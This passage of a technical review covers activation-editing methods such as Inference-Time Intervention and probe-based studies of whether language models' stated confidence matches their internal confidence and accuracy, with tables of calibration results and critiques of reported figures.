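A model could also learn to hedge based on cues in the question, such as the mention of an obscure person, rather than on its internal confidence. Its hedging would still look faithful on many tests, because models usually have low internal confidence about obscure people. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the model's internal confidence without changing the question, and see whether the hedging changes too.

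## Experiments that edit activations toward truth

Activation editing is meant to make a model's answers true more often without further training. It is based on the idea that a model's activations may distinguish true statements from false ones even when its answers don't. Most studies count how many answers become true, and very few measure calibration.

### How Inference-Time Intervention works

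*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, ITI. It edits attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The paper mainly used Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method has five steps.

1. Pair the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run each pair through the model and record the output of every head at the last token.
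2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell the true pairs from the false ones. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate on pairs outside its training data.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that leads from its average output on false pairs to its average output on true pairs.
5. While the model writes its answer, shift each selected head along its direction at every new token:

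new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength of the edit. Li and colleagues tried a range of values for α and chose 15.

The size of the improvement depended on the direction of the shift. Without the edit, 30.5% of LLaMA-7B's answers were both truthful and informative. The share was 31.2% with shifts in random directions, 34.8% with shifts along the probes' weights, and 42.3% with shifts along the difference between the averages.

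The added vector is the same for every question, so a developer can store it in the model's weights with almost no extra computation. But the edit is therefore equally strong whether the model's confidence in an answer is very high or very low.

### A large gain in truthfulness

ITI's most cited result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. ITI raised its TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The arrows in the table point from the unedited model to the same model with ITI.

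| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0 → 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 | 0 → 1.41 |

The first column, which the paper's abstract calls truthfulness, is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The second factor is needed because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Abstention explains little of Alpaca's gain, since its share of informative answers fell only from 99% to 98%. For Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, that share fell from 93% to 84%.

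The multiple-choice scores improved much less. In that test, researchers check whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, without having it write anything. ITI therefore changed what Alpaca wrote far more than how it ranked the listed answers.

The same directions also improved accuracy somewhat on other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, and from 89.6% to 91.1% when choosing between the right answer to a TriviaQA question and a plausible false one.

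Li and colleagues tracked cross-entropy and KL divergence on ordinary web text to see how much the edit disturbed the model, but they did not measure calibration. Cross-entropy rose from 2.56 to 2.92, so the edited Alpaca typically gave the actual next token about 70% of the probability it gave before. KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predictions are from the original's, so it can't show which model is better calibrated. Neither metric measures how well the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy.

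The theoretical argument for expecting calibration is also weaker after the edit. It assumes that pretraining left no easy way to lower the cross-entropy, but removing the vector is an easy way to lower an edited model's cross-entropy.

### Matching the strength to the evidence

Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best strength. The following idealized argument, which they do not make, shows how strength could affect calibration.

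Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two options, one of which is true, and a probe on its activations picks the true option 73% of the time. An edit then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever option the probe picks.

| Added to log-odds | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
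| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Adding 1 makes the model more accurate and keeps it calibrated. Adding 3 gives the same accuracy, but the model's confidence is 95%. The stronger edit produces far more correct answers than no edit, but its log score is worse.

In general, a probe with accuracy a justifies a shift of log[a/(1 − a)], which is about 1 for 73% accuracy. Editing preserves calibration only if its strength matches the evidence the probe adds.

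A shift that is too large can also lower accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A a 90% probability and the probe favors option B. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the model's, the correct shift lowers the probability of A to 77%. A shift of 3 lowers it to 31%, so the model switches to B with 69% confidence, although B is right only 23% of the time.

The right shift is smaller if the model's probabilities already reflect some of what the probe detects, and zero if they reflect all of it. However, a model that starts out underconfident may become better calibrated after a shift larger than the evidence justifies.

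### How much a truth probe reveals

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and used one to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a real probe provides. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe marked 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right.

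It follows that the probe accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Its approval should therefore add only about 0.4 to the log-odds that an answer is right, while its rejection should subtract about 1.6. A fixed shift of 1 would be too strong in the first case and too weak in the second. (These figures start from the model's average accuracy. The correct shifts would be different if they started from the model's own confidence in each answer.)

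The evidence also depends on the model, since a direction that represents truth in one model may represent something narrower in another. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Some of the probes were badly calibrated themselves. On several reading tests, adding worked examples to the prompt made the probes better at separating true from false but worsened their calibration, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. A developer who wanted to use a probe's probabilities to set the strength of an edit would first have to recalibrate the probe.

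Editing many heads also risks counting the same evidence several times. When Li and colleagues trained one probe on all the heads together, its accuracy was 84.4%, barely above the 83.3% of the best single head, so the heads contain much the same information. Starting from even odds, a verdict that is 83% accurate justifies a log-odds shift of about 1.6. If two heads each contribute that much, the total is 3.2 and the confidence rises to 96%. ITI shifts 48 heads. The later layers don't simply add up these shifts as log-odds, so this calculation gives a reason to suspect overconfidence but doesn't estimate its size.

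### Why tuning can favor edits that are too strong

Researchers usually choose how strongly to edit activations by testing several strengths and keeping the one with the best results. Whether this protects calibration depends on how they score the results.

In the two-option example, accuracy is 73% for every positive shift, so it can't show whether a shift is too strong. The average probability of the true option rises from 50% with no edit to 61% with a shift of 1 and 71% with a shift of 3. It keeps rising toward 73% as the shift grows, so it is highest for excessive shifts. This average is one minus the absolute error, the improper score that favors extreme reports.

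Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a set of tests for steering methods, choose each method's strength with a version of this average. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, instead choose the strength that performs best on validation questions, but first discard any setting whose average KL divergence from the original model is above 0.1. That limits the damage an edit can do without aiming for the right strength. (ITI's KL divergence for Alpaca was 0.61, though on different text.)

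Using a proper score on held-out questions would solve the problem in the example, since both the Brier score and the log score are lowest at a shift of 1. Theory also supports the concern that strong edits sharpen probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in an idealized model, raising the steering strength makes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept fall while those of the target tokens are still rising.

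### A doubtful measurement of ITI's calibration

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports calibration figures for ITI as a baseline for its own method. The table shows these results for Mistral-7B's instruct model on multiple-choice questions. The number before each arrow is for few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt without editing activations, and the number after it is for ITI. RACE tests reading comprehension, Math-MC tests mathematics, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

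| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 59.0% | 0.185 → 0.177 | 0.226 → 0.226 | 0.724 → 0.696 |
| RACE | 61.4% → 61.5% | 0.032 → 0.120 | 0.197 → 0.178 | 0.576 → 0.684 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% → 27.6% | 0.202 → 0.759 | 0.294 → 0.516 | 0.916 → 1.568 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% → 74.4% | 0.329 → 0.122 | 0.243 → 0.218 | 0.679 → 0.634 |

Taken at face value, the results show that ITI hardly affected calibration on MMLU, badly damaged it on RACE and Math-MC, and greatly improved it on HellaSwag. Accuracy stayed the same on RACE and fell on the other three tests.

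The HellaSwag result would make sense if the unedited model was underconfident. Its accuracy was 81%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.19 of its ECE of 0.329. If the model was underconfident throughout, ITI raised its average confidence from about 48% to 62% while its accuracy fell, which narrowed the gap between them.

On RACE, ECE and the log score got worse while the Brier score improved. This is possible if the edit made confidence more informative but too extreme. Accuracy barely changed, so the Brier score's uncertainty term stayed at 0.237. Reliability is at least the square of ECE, so it must have risen to 0.014 or more. For the Brier score to fall to 0.178, resolution must have risen from about 0.04 to at least 0.07. The log score could still get worse because it penalizes near-certain errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Recalibration could repair a model whose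 confidence is informative but too extreme.

However, the figures are probably too unreliable to support any of these interpretations. The Math-MC row reports an ECE of 0.759 and a Brier score of 0.516, which is impossible because a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE (0.576 here).

The results for the other two models raise a more serious doubt. The next table shows the ratio of ECE with ITI to ECE without it on the four tests Miao and colleagues used to see how well their method transfers.

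| Test | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Math-MC | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3.77 |

The ratios are the same for all three models, and on Math-MC the ratios for accuracy, the Brier score and the log score also match. Three different models would not respond to an edit in identical proportions, so the ITI figures for at least two models are probably rescaled copies rather than separate measurements. The figures for CORAL don't follow this pattern.

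The comparison may also be unfair to ITI, because researchers who propose a new method have little incentive to tune a rival one. Unlike the original, this version of ITI shifted the heads only at the last token and did not scale the shift by the standard deviation. The comparison therefore does not establish how ITI affects calibration.

### How CORAL corrects the probabilities

CORAL reads the activations but doesn't change them. For each answer option, Miao and colleagues run the question and the option through the model and average one layer's activations over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the residual, the gap between the right probability for that option and the probability p that the model gave it:

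residual = 1 − p if the option is right, −p if it is wrong

They adjust the predictions to sum to zero across the options and add them to the original probabilities. They then set any negative results to zero and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

The network learns by minimizing squared error, so its best prediction is the average residual for options with similar activations. Suppose the model gives some options a probability of 80%, but options with those activations are right only 60% of the time. Their average residual is −0.2, and adding it lowers the probability to the correct 60%. The size of the correction therefore matches the evidence, as it should under the log-odds argument. Miao and colleagues tried multiplying the corrections by factors from 0.25 to 3, and a factor of 1 worked best.

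They mistakenly write that a perfectly calibrated model has a residual of zero for every option, which is true only of a model that is always right and always certain. If a calibrated model gives 70% to options that are right 70% of the time, its residuals are 0.3 for the right ones and −0.7 for the wrong ones, and only their average is zero. The mistake doesn't affect the method, because the network predicts averages.

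The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. Math-MC, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA were not part of the network's training data.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 |
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% → 45.7% | 0.202 → 0.032 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% → 82.4% | 0.329 → 0.031 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% → 63.2% | 0.114 → 0.107 |

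Accuracy rose on every test and ECE never got worse. Averaged across three models and the four transfer tests, accuracy improved by 14% and ECE by 49% relative to few-shot prompting.

CORAL's gains in accuracy are more interesting than its gains in ECE, because temperature scaling can't change which option ranks first. The accuracy gains suggest that the activations contain information about correctness that the option probabilities lack. The ECE gains are harder to credit to the activations, because CORAL was trained on 8,400 to 10,000 labeled questions and the baselines didn't include a temperature fitted to the same questions. CORAL also works only when someone supplies a list of options.

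In the same paper, Miao and colleagues also ran a small test of real activation editing. They split DeepSeek-7B's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Removing any one of 300 selected features changed ECE by about 0.0001 on average. Steering with the 128 most promising features lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and raised ECE by 0.0014. CorrSteer, an existing method that also steers with such features, changed ECE on MMLU from 0.221 to 0.220 and left accuracy at 51%. These edits preserved calibration only because they had almost no effect on the model.

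### Choosing a strength for each question

A single steering strength suits some questions better than others. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), standard strengths failed to shift the replies to about a quarter of the prompts. Much stronger edits shifted nearly all of those replies, but often made them incoherent or off topic.

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts ITI to each question. Its method, LITO, has the model answer at five intervention strengths from 5 to 25. A small recurrent network takes the activations behind the five answers in order and predicts whether each answer is right. LITO gives the most confident of the answers predicted to be right, or replies "I have no comment" if there are none.

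They score the results with

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

where truthfulness is the share of questions on which the model is either right or declines to answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, LITO raised the score of Llama2-Chat-7B from 29.2 to 38.8. ITI reached only 31.7 at its best fixed strength, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

Abstaining at random can raise a model's TA score. A model that answers every question and is right on 30% of them scores 30. If it declined 29% of the questions at random, its score would rise to 33, even though it would give fewer right answers. LITO's gain is larger than random abstention could produce, so its network must distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

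Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't include ECE or a Brier score in their main results. Their method, LITO, adapts the edit to the question, but its last step may inflate confidence. The highest of several confidence values is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, so the token probability of the chosen answer would probably be too high. LITO uses these probabilities only to rank answers, so this isn't a problem unless someone reports them as confidence.

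Adapting the strength has also helped when the target is confidence instead of truth. Choosing a strength for each question let Miao and Ungar reduce the ECE of stated confidence by a factor of four to seven. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that partly suppressing an overconfidence direction usually worked better than suppressing it fully.

### Directions for honesty

In representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers run pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts through a model and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. They use a standard statistical method to find the main direction in which these differences vary, then add that direction to the output of a whole layer, whereas ITI edits selected heads.

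The direction had little effect when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues applied it to factual questions. At the best of the five strengths they tried, Llama2-Chat-7B's TA score rose from 29.2 to 29.4 on Natural Questions, from 70.0 to 70.6 on TriviaQA and from 42.6 to 43.4 on TruthfulQA.

Steering for honesty has done much better on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it expressed in a neutral setting. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the relevant fact was in the model's knowledge or in the prompt.

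*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a way to spread the edit over many layers, with most of it in the middle of the chosen range. This made six of seven models more honest on MASK than no steering or a single-layer edit with the same total amount of steering.

MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it otherwise indicates that it believes, so a model that sincerely repeats a popular myth passes. This is closer to faithful confidence than to accuracy or calibration, but MASK treats belief as yes or no. A model that leans 60% toward an answer and states it as certain would count as honest, so a model's score could rise even if its overconfidence got much worse.

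### Tests of side effects

Researchers have begun to measure the side effects of steering. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three small models and looked for changes in nine areas, which included bias, reasoning and political views but not calibration. Steering to reduce hallucination had mixed success. It also shifted the models' political views, in one case by 25% to the right and in another by 28% to the left.

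An edit can also reduce false statements by making the model say less. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that, in models that describe images, stronger steering with one common method reduced hallucination but made the descriptions progressively shorter. A lower count of false claims would then look like an improvement even if the remaining claims were no more reliable.

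In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models stayed fluent, kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, and still answered correctly from memory when there was no document. But they became more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading documents, apparently because the edit had increased their reliance on any text in the prompt, reliable or not. Goyal and Daumé evaluated only the text the models wrote and left the probabilities of their answers to future work.

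Ding and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence. They tested ITI at one fixed strength on multiple-choice questions and recorded how often a model chose the target answer and the average probability it gave that answer.

| Hallucination task | Target answer chosen | Average probability of target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% → 88% | 59% → 83% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% → 70% | 53% → 66% |
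| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 52% | 46% → 51% |
| Gemma-7B | 72% → 78% | 66% → 75% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the edit changed the probabilities without changing how often the model chose the target answer. The effect also weakened when the researchers encoded the prompts in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average probability then fell from 83% to 48%.

An average probability can't show whether a model is calibrated, because it mixes confidence in right answers with doubt about wrong ones. But computing it requires the probability of the target answer on every question, so anyone who repeats these tests could also calculate ECE and the Brier score from the option probabilities with almost no extra work.

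## Measurements of internal and stated confidence

Other researchers have compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence it states, without trying to change its answers. They mainly ask whether the internal signal is still usable when the stated confidence is inflated.

### Three kinds of confidence on the same questions

In an October 2026 audit, Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. They fixed their hypotheses and criteria for success in advance. They compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a linear probe applied to the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

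Ghosh and colleagues asked for stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, the questions should have ranked similarly in all three, and the researchers required a correlation of at least 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

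One reason is that stated confidence varied too little to correlate strongly with anything, with 13,121 of 15,000 replies giving 90 or higher. But the models' choices to answer or pass were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher.

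All three signals were available for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. The table uses the label format for stated confidence.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement among samples had the worst ECE of the three signals, but it had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence. A developer who chose by ECE would have picked the least informative signal. The low ECE of stated confidence is also little evidence about the calibration of the models' original statements, because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated them for each model and question set. After recalibration, most of the values were close to the models' average accuracy.

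The probe was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, not whether its answer would be right. It was therefore unlikely to do better than directly measuring that disagreement.

### Failed hypotheses and a simple text baseline

Most of the audit's five hypotheses failed. Ghosh and colleagues had expected consistent formats, and had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. On the full test data, the three signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank. Ghosh and colleagues also found no consistent link between features of a question, such as its length, and the gap between stated confidence and the other signals.

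The planned test gave only marginal support to the prediction that probes would start to work at earlier layers for factual questions than for mathematics. A finer test designed afterwards gave more support. Larger models did not show the effect earlier, as the hypothesis had also predicted.

The remaining hypothesis was the most relevant to post-training because it compared the 7-billion-parameter base model with its instruct version. Ghosh and colleagues could not test it because the base model used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", which was too little variation for their analysis.

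To check whether the probes detected anything beyond the wording of the question, they also trained a baseline classifier on word counts alone, giving rare words more weight. For 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, this baseline did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. Probes at these early layers may therefore have learned little more than which topics are hard for a model.

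Probes on later layers did better. The probes' best layers had an average AUROC of 0.88 on the factual sets, compared with 0.81 for the word-count baseline. That gap somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because it uses the best of 21 layers and leaves out cases where no layer beat the baseline.

A similar word-count baseline did worse in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.59 at predicting whether a model would reject its answer, change it, or get its second attempt right. How much a probe adds to a text baseline depends on the questions and on what it has to predict, so a probe's high AUROC is hard to interpret without such a baseline for comparison.

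### Where stated confidence forms

A model might work out its stated confidence only when asked, or retrieve an assessment it formed while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a colon after which the model gave its rating. Each position can only draw on earlier text, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating.

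The researchers intervened in several ways:

- **Steering.** Adding a confidence vector at the line break changed the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break did nothing.
- **Patching.** Replacing the answer's activations with averages from other questions lowered the rating to the bottom category. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence.
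- **Swapping.** Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the text stayed the same.
- **Blocking.** Preventing the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a shorter prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

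These results suggest that the model forms an assessment just after its answer and retrieves it later. This probably isn't the only mechanism, because patching restored only part of the confidence, and blocking the line break had no effect with the original, longer prompt. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers infer that the rating reflects a richer evaluation than token probability. However, average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

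### Whether truth and confidence are separate

Miao and Ungar looked for the direction in a model's activations that best predicts its accuracy and the one that best predicts its stated confidence. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

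The geometry is weaker evidence than it seems because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Perpendicular directions can also carry correlated information. For example, height and weight have perpendicular axes on a chart, but taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar also found that groups of ten directions were about as far apart as random groups, but this comparison has the same limitation. A more direct test would measure whether the two readings rise and fall together across questions.

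The result also depends on how researchers calculate the directions. Miao and Ungar tried subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values. The similarity then reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when they asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. The prompt clearly affects the similarity, but this explanation is doubtful because they asked for the rating before the solution and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning.

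Their steering experiment is better evidence that the internal signal is usable. For each mathematics problem, a probe predicted the model's chance of success, and the researchers then chose the steering strength that would, on average, make the model state that probability as its confidence.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, steered | Brier score, stated | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
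| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the four to seven given in the paper's summary. The Brier scores look very low because Miao and Ungar compared average confidence with the share of 50 attempts that succeeded, instead of scoring each attempt as right or wrong, which leaves out the part of the score that comes from unpredictable outcomes. The results are also averages over 50 steered statements, while a user would see only one.

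Steering a model toward a probe's prediction has limited practical value, because anyone who can read the activations could show users the prediction directly. But it shows that the model's own statements can convey the same information.

### Side effects in larger reasoning models

Changing a model's confidence may change more than the confidence it states. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that often reach an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and check it again. In about 87% of their solutions, the models proposed only one distinct answer but repeated it several times before stopping.

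Cheng and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after each proposed answer and calculated a direction from the activations behind high and low ratings. Adding this direction lowered the probability of a word like "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. Steering toward confidence partway through a solution led to about four fewer further proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

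In the reverse test, a direction calculated from the difference between stopping and continuing had little effect on stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their results mean that an edit intended to correct a model's stated confidence could also change how thoroughly the model checks its work.

### Suppressing an overconfidence direction

*Wired for Overconfidence* traces inflated confidence to particular components of two small instruct models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers had each model answer a question and then state its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and selected the cases where this made the model much less confident. They then searched for the components responsible for this drop in confidence.

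Ten components in each model had an outsized effect. Most were in the middle and late layers, consistent with the late rise in confidence that Huang's group observed. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

These components respond to a change of answer whether or not the new answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer "politician", the plausible but wrong "priest", and the nonsensical "board game". Across many questions, all three kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. The models seem to favor their own answers, which is similar to the effect of presenting an answer as the assistant's own.

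But the researchers selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the ten main components were all different, so the models may also have a pathway that responds to truth.

To suppress the overconfidence, the researchers calculated the average change that replacing the answer caused in the ten components, then subtracted a multiple of that change while the model stated its confidence. The table gives the results on PopQA.

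| Strength | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier score | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

The best steering strength was in the middle of the range. For Qwen, 0.5 gave both the lowest ECE and the lowest Brier score. For Llama, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE but worsened the Brier score. The steering did not change the model's answers, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score stayed the same. If reliability improved along with ECE, resolution must have fallen by at least 0.015. The stronger edit brought average confidence closer to accuracy but removed some of the differences in confidence that help a reader find the errors.

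Gains on MMLU were smaller. At its best strength, steering lowered ECE from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

Adjusting the stated numbers with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labeled examples, gave a lower ECE than steering in all four of the paper's comparisons. For Qwen on real Google searches, the ECE was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with the best steering strength. The researchers do not present steering as a superior method, and it is useful here mainly as evidence that these components cause much of the inflation.

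### Why probes can beat a model's answers

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) used two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, to test whether a model is lying when a probe detects that its answer is false. For yes-or-no questions, science questions and true-or-false claims, it compared the probability each model assigned to an answer with the prediction of a linear probe.

The probes were more accurate on all three sets. For GPT-J, their advantage ranged from 0.7 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions to 20.6 on the claims. If the models were lying, there should have been many cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these only among the claims, where the probes also made many errors.

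When the model and the probe disagreed, one of them was usually uncertain. Often the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe gave a probability near 50%. The probe did better in these cases because it was better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because it had access to a hidden correct answer. The model did better than the probe on some other questions, and averaging the two improved accuracy in four of six tests.

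Some of the probes' advantage came from training on many labeled examples, which the models did not have. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the claims, but scored 1.7 points lower on the yes-or-no questions.

### Probes trained to estimate confidence

A probe can be useful even if it reveals no hidden knowledge. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) introduced ActCab, a linear probe designed to give calibrated confidence. It averages the last layer's activations over an answer's tokens and predicts whether the answer is right.

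They first train preliminary probes on parts of the data and use them to sort the remaining answers into ten bins. They then train the final probe using the accuracy of each answer's bin as its label, instead of 0 or 1. An answer in a bin with 70% accuracy gets a label of 0.7, whether or not it is right. The table shows average results for Llama2-7b on five sets of questions.

| Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score |
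|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.462 | 0.443 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.125 | 0.216 |
| Token probability | 0.118 | 0.206 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.112 | 0.210 |
| LitCab | 0.089 | 0.199 |
| ActCab, labels of 0 and 1 | 0.080 | 0.177 |
| ActCab | 0.054 | 0.172 |

LitCab is an earlier method that trains a layer to adjust the model's token scores. ActCab's ECE was 39% lower than LitCab's, but most of its advantage in Brier score came from WikiQA, the smallest test set. On the other four sets, ActCab averaged a Brier score of 0.189 and LitCab averaged 0.195. On Natural Questions, agreement among samples had a better Brier score than ActCab, as in Ghosh and colleagues' audit.

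Newer evidence covers models that reason before answering. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on TriviaQA, using the activations between the model's reasoning and its answer. They then applied the probe unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The results are for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
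| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe was much better calibrated than the stated confidence on every set. But on SimpleQA Verified, stating 0% every time would have given an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's.

The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

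Xi and colleagues then used the probe to train the model's stated confidence. They collected the model's own solutions, replaced the confidence in each with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the base model on the result. In one example, the model had wrongly named York as the first European City of Culture in the UK with 85% confidence, and they changed only the confidence, to 66%. After training, average ECE on the three unfamiliar sets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original assistant. The model can therefore be trained to express the internal signal in its stated confidence, so users don't need access to its activations.

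### How much of the advantage is calibration

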